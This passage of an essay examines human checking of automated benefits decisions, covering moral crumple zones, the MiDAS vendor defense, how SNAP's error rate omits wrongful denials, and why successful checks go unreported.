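Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers. If an agency can blame the caseworker who approved a wrong answer, it has less reason to pay for the time and tools needed for a real check.

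In the experiments, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, but they could see the evidence and had time to look at it. Blaming a caseworker who had neither the evidence nor the time to check it is unlikely to improve the next answer, and it might lead the caseworker to reject correct answers out of caution.

The examiners who used MiDAS were not on trial, but the companies that helped build it cited the examiners' supposed decisions as a legal defense. The companies argued that the agency was solely responsible and that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The court rejected both arguments at that stage, partly because the agency's rules had dictated the result no matter who applied them. An agency should expect a vendor to use the same defense if its contract requires a caseworker to approve every answer.

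### The denials that SNAP's error rate leaves out

A benefits office may also check carefully but only for some kinds of mistakes. SNAP's payment error rate, for example, leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly turned away. The ACLU of Michigan argues that this gives states an incentive to "err on the side of denials".

The headline rate can leave out a mistake when its consequences are more serious. Suppose an eligibility worker wrongly refuses the 63-year-old's medical deduction. If the household gets a smaller benefit as a result, the mistake counts as an underpayment. If the refusal pushes the household's income over the eligibility limit, the state denies the application and the mistake doesn't affect the headline rate.

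A state that issues $2 billion a year in benefits would pay $200 million of that if its error rate were 8.1%, but $100 million if the rate were 7.9%. Eliminating $4 million in counted errors would therefore save the state $100 million. Correcting wrongful denials would save it nothing under this formula.

Because the payment error rate doesn't count wrongful denials, an office that is short of time could end up checking citations only in approvals. Suppose an assistant's mistakes would cause 100 overpayments and 100 wrongful denials. If staff check only the approvals and catch 60% of the errors there, they prevent 60 overpayments and no wrongful denials. Measured by the payment error rate, checking would appear to eliminate 60% of the assistant's errors, but it would eliminate only 30%.

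The ACLU's argument has limits. Underpayments do count, so a state can't improve its rate just by giving every household less. States also review denials separately, and clients can appeal them. The incentive doesn't prove that any state has acted on it, and the ACLU has not shown that Michigan's current case-review tool has caused a wrongful denial. But a faulty system has brought Michigan a lot of money before. The state's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the budget (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). To counter the incentive, an office could check a fixed share of the answers that would lead to a denial and report the results separately.

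### Successful checks make no news

Cases like these are a weak basis for conclusions because journalists and courts pay attention to failures. If a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, Charlotin never hears about it. Similarly, a client never learns of the mistake when a caseworker notices that a 45-year-old can't deduct mileage and corrects the answer. There could have been thousands of successful checks for every failure described here.

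These cases can't show how often checking fails. Many failures go unnoticed, so we also can't conclude that checking usually works. ProPublica needed internal documents to discover how quickly Cigna's doctors were signing denials. In Michigan, some people learned of a fraud finding only when the state took their tax refund. A wrong answer about a SNAP deduction is even easier to miss, since the client may receive only a little less each month and have no reason to suspect an error.

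The cases could therefore make checking look worse or better than it is. Citizens Advice's supervisors correct AI drafts, and these successes rarely reach the news, but no one can tell from the corrections how many mistakes the supervisors missed.
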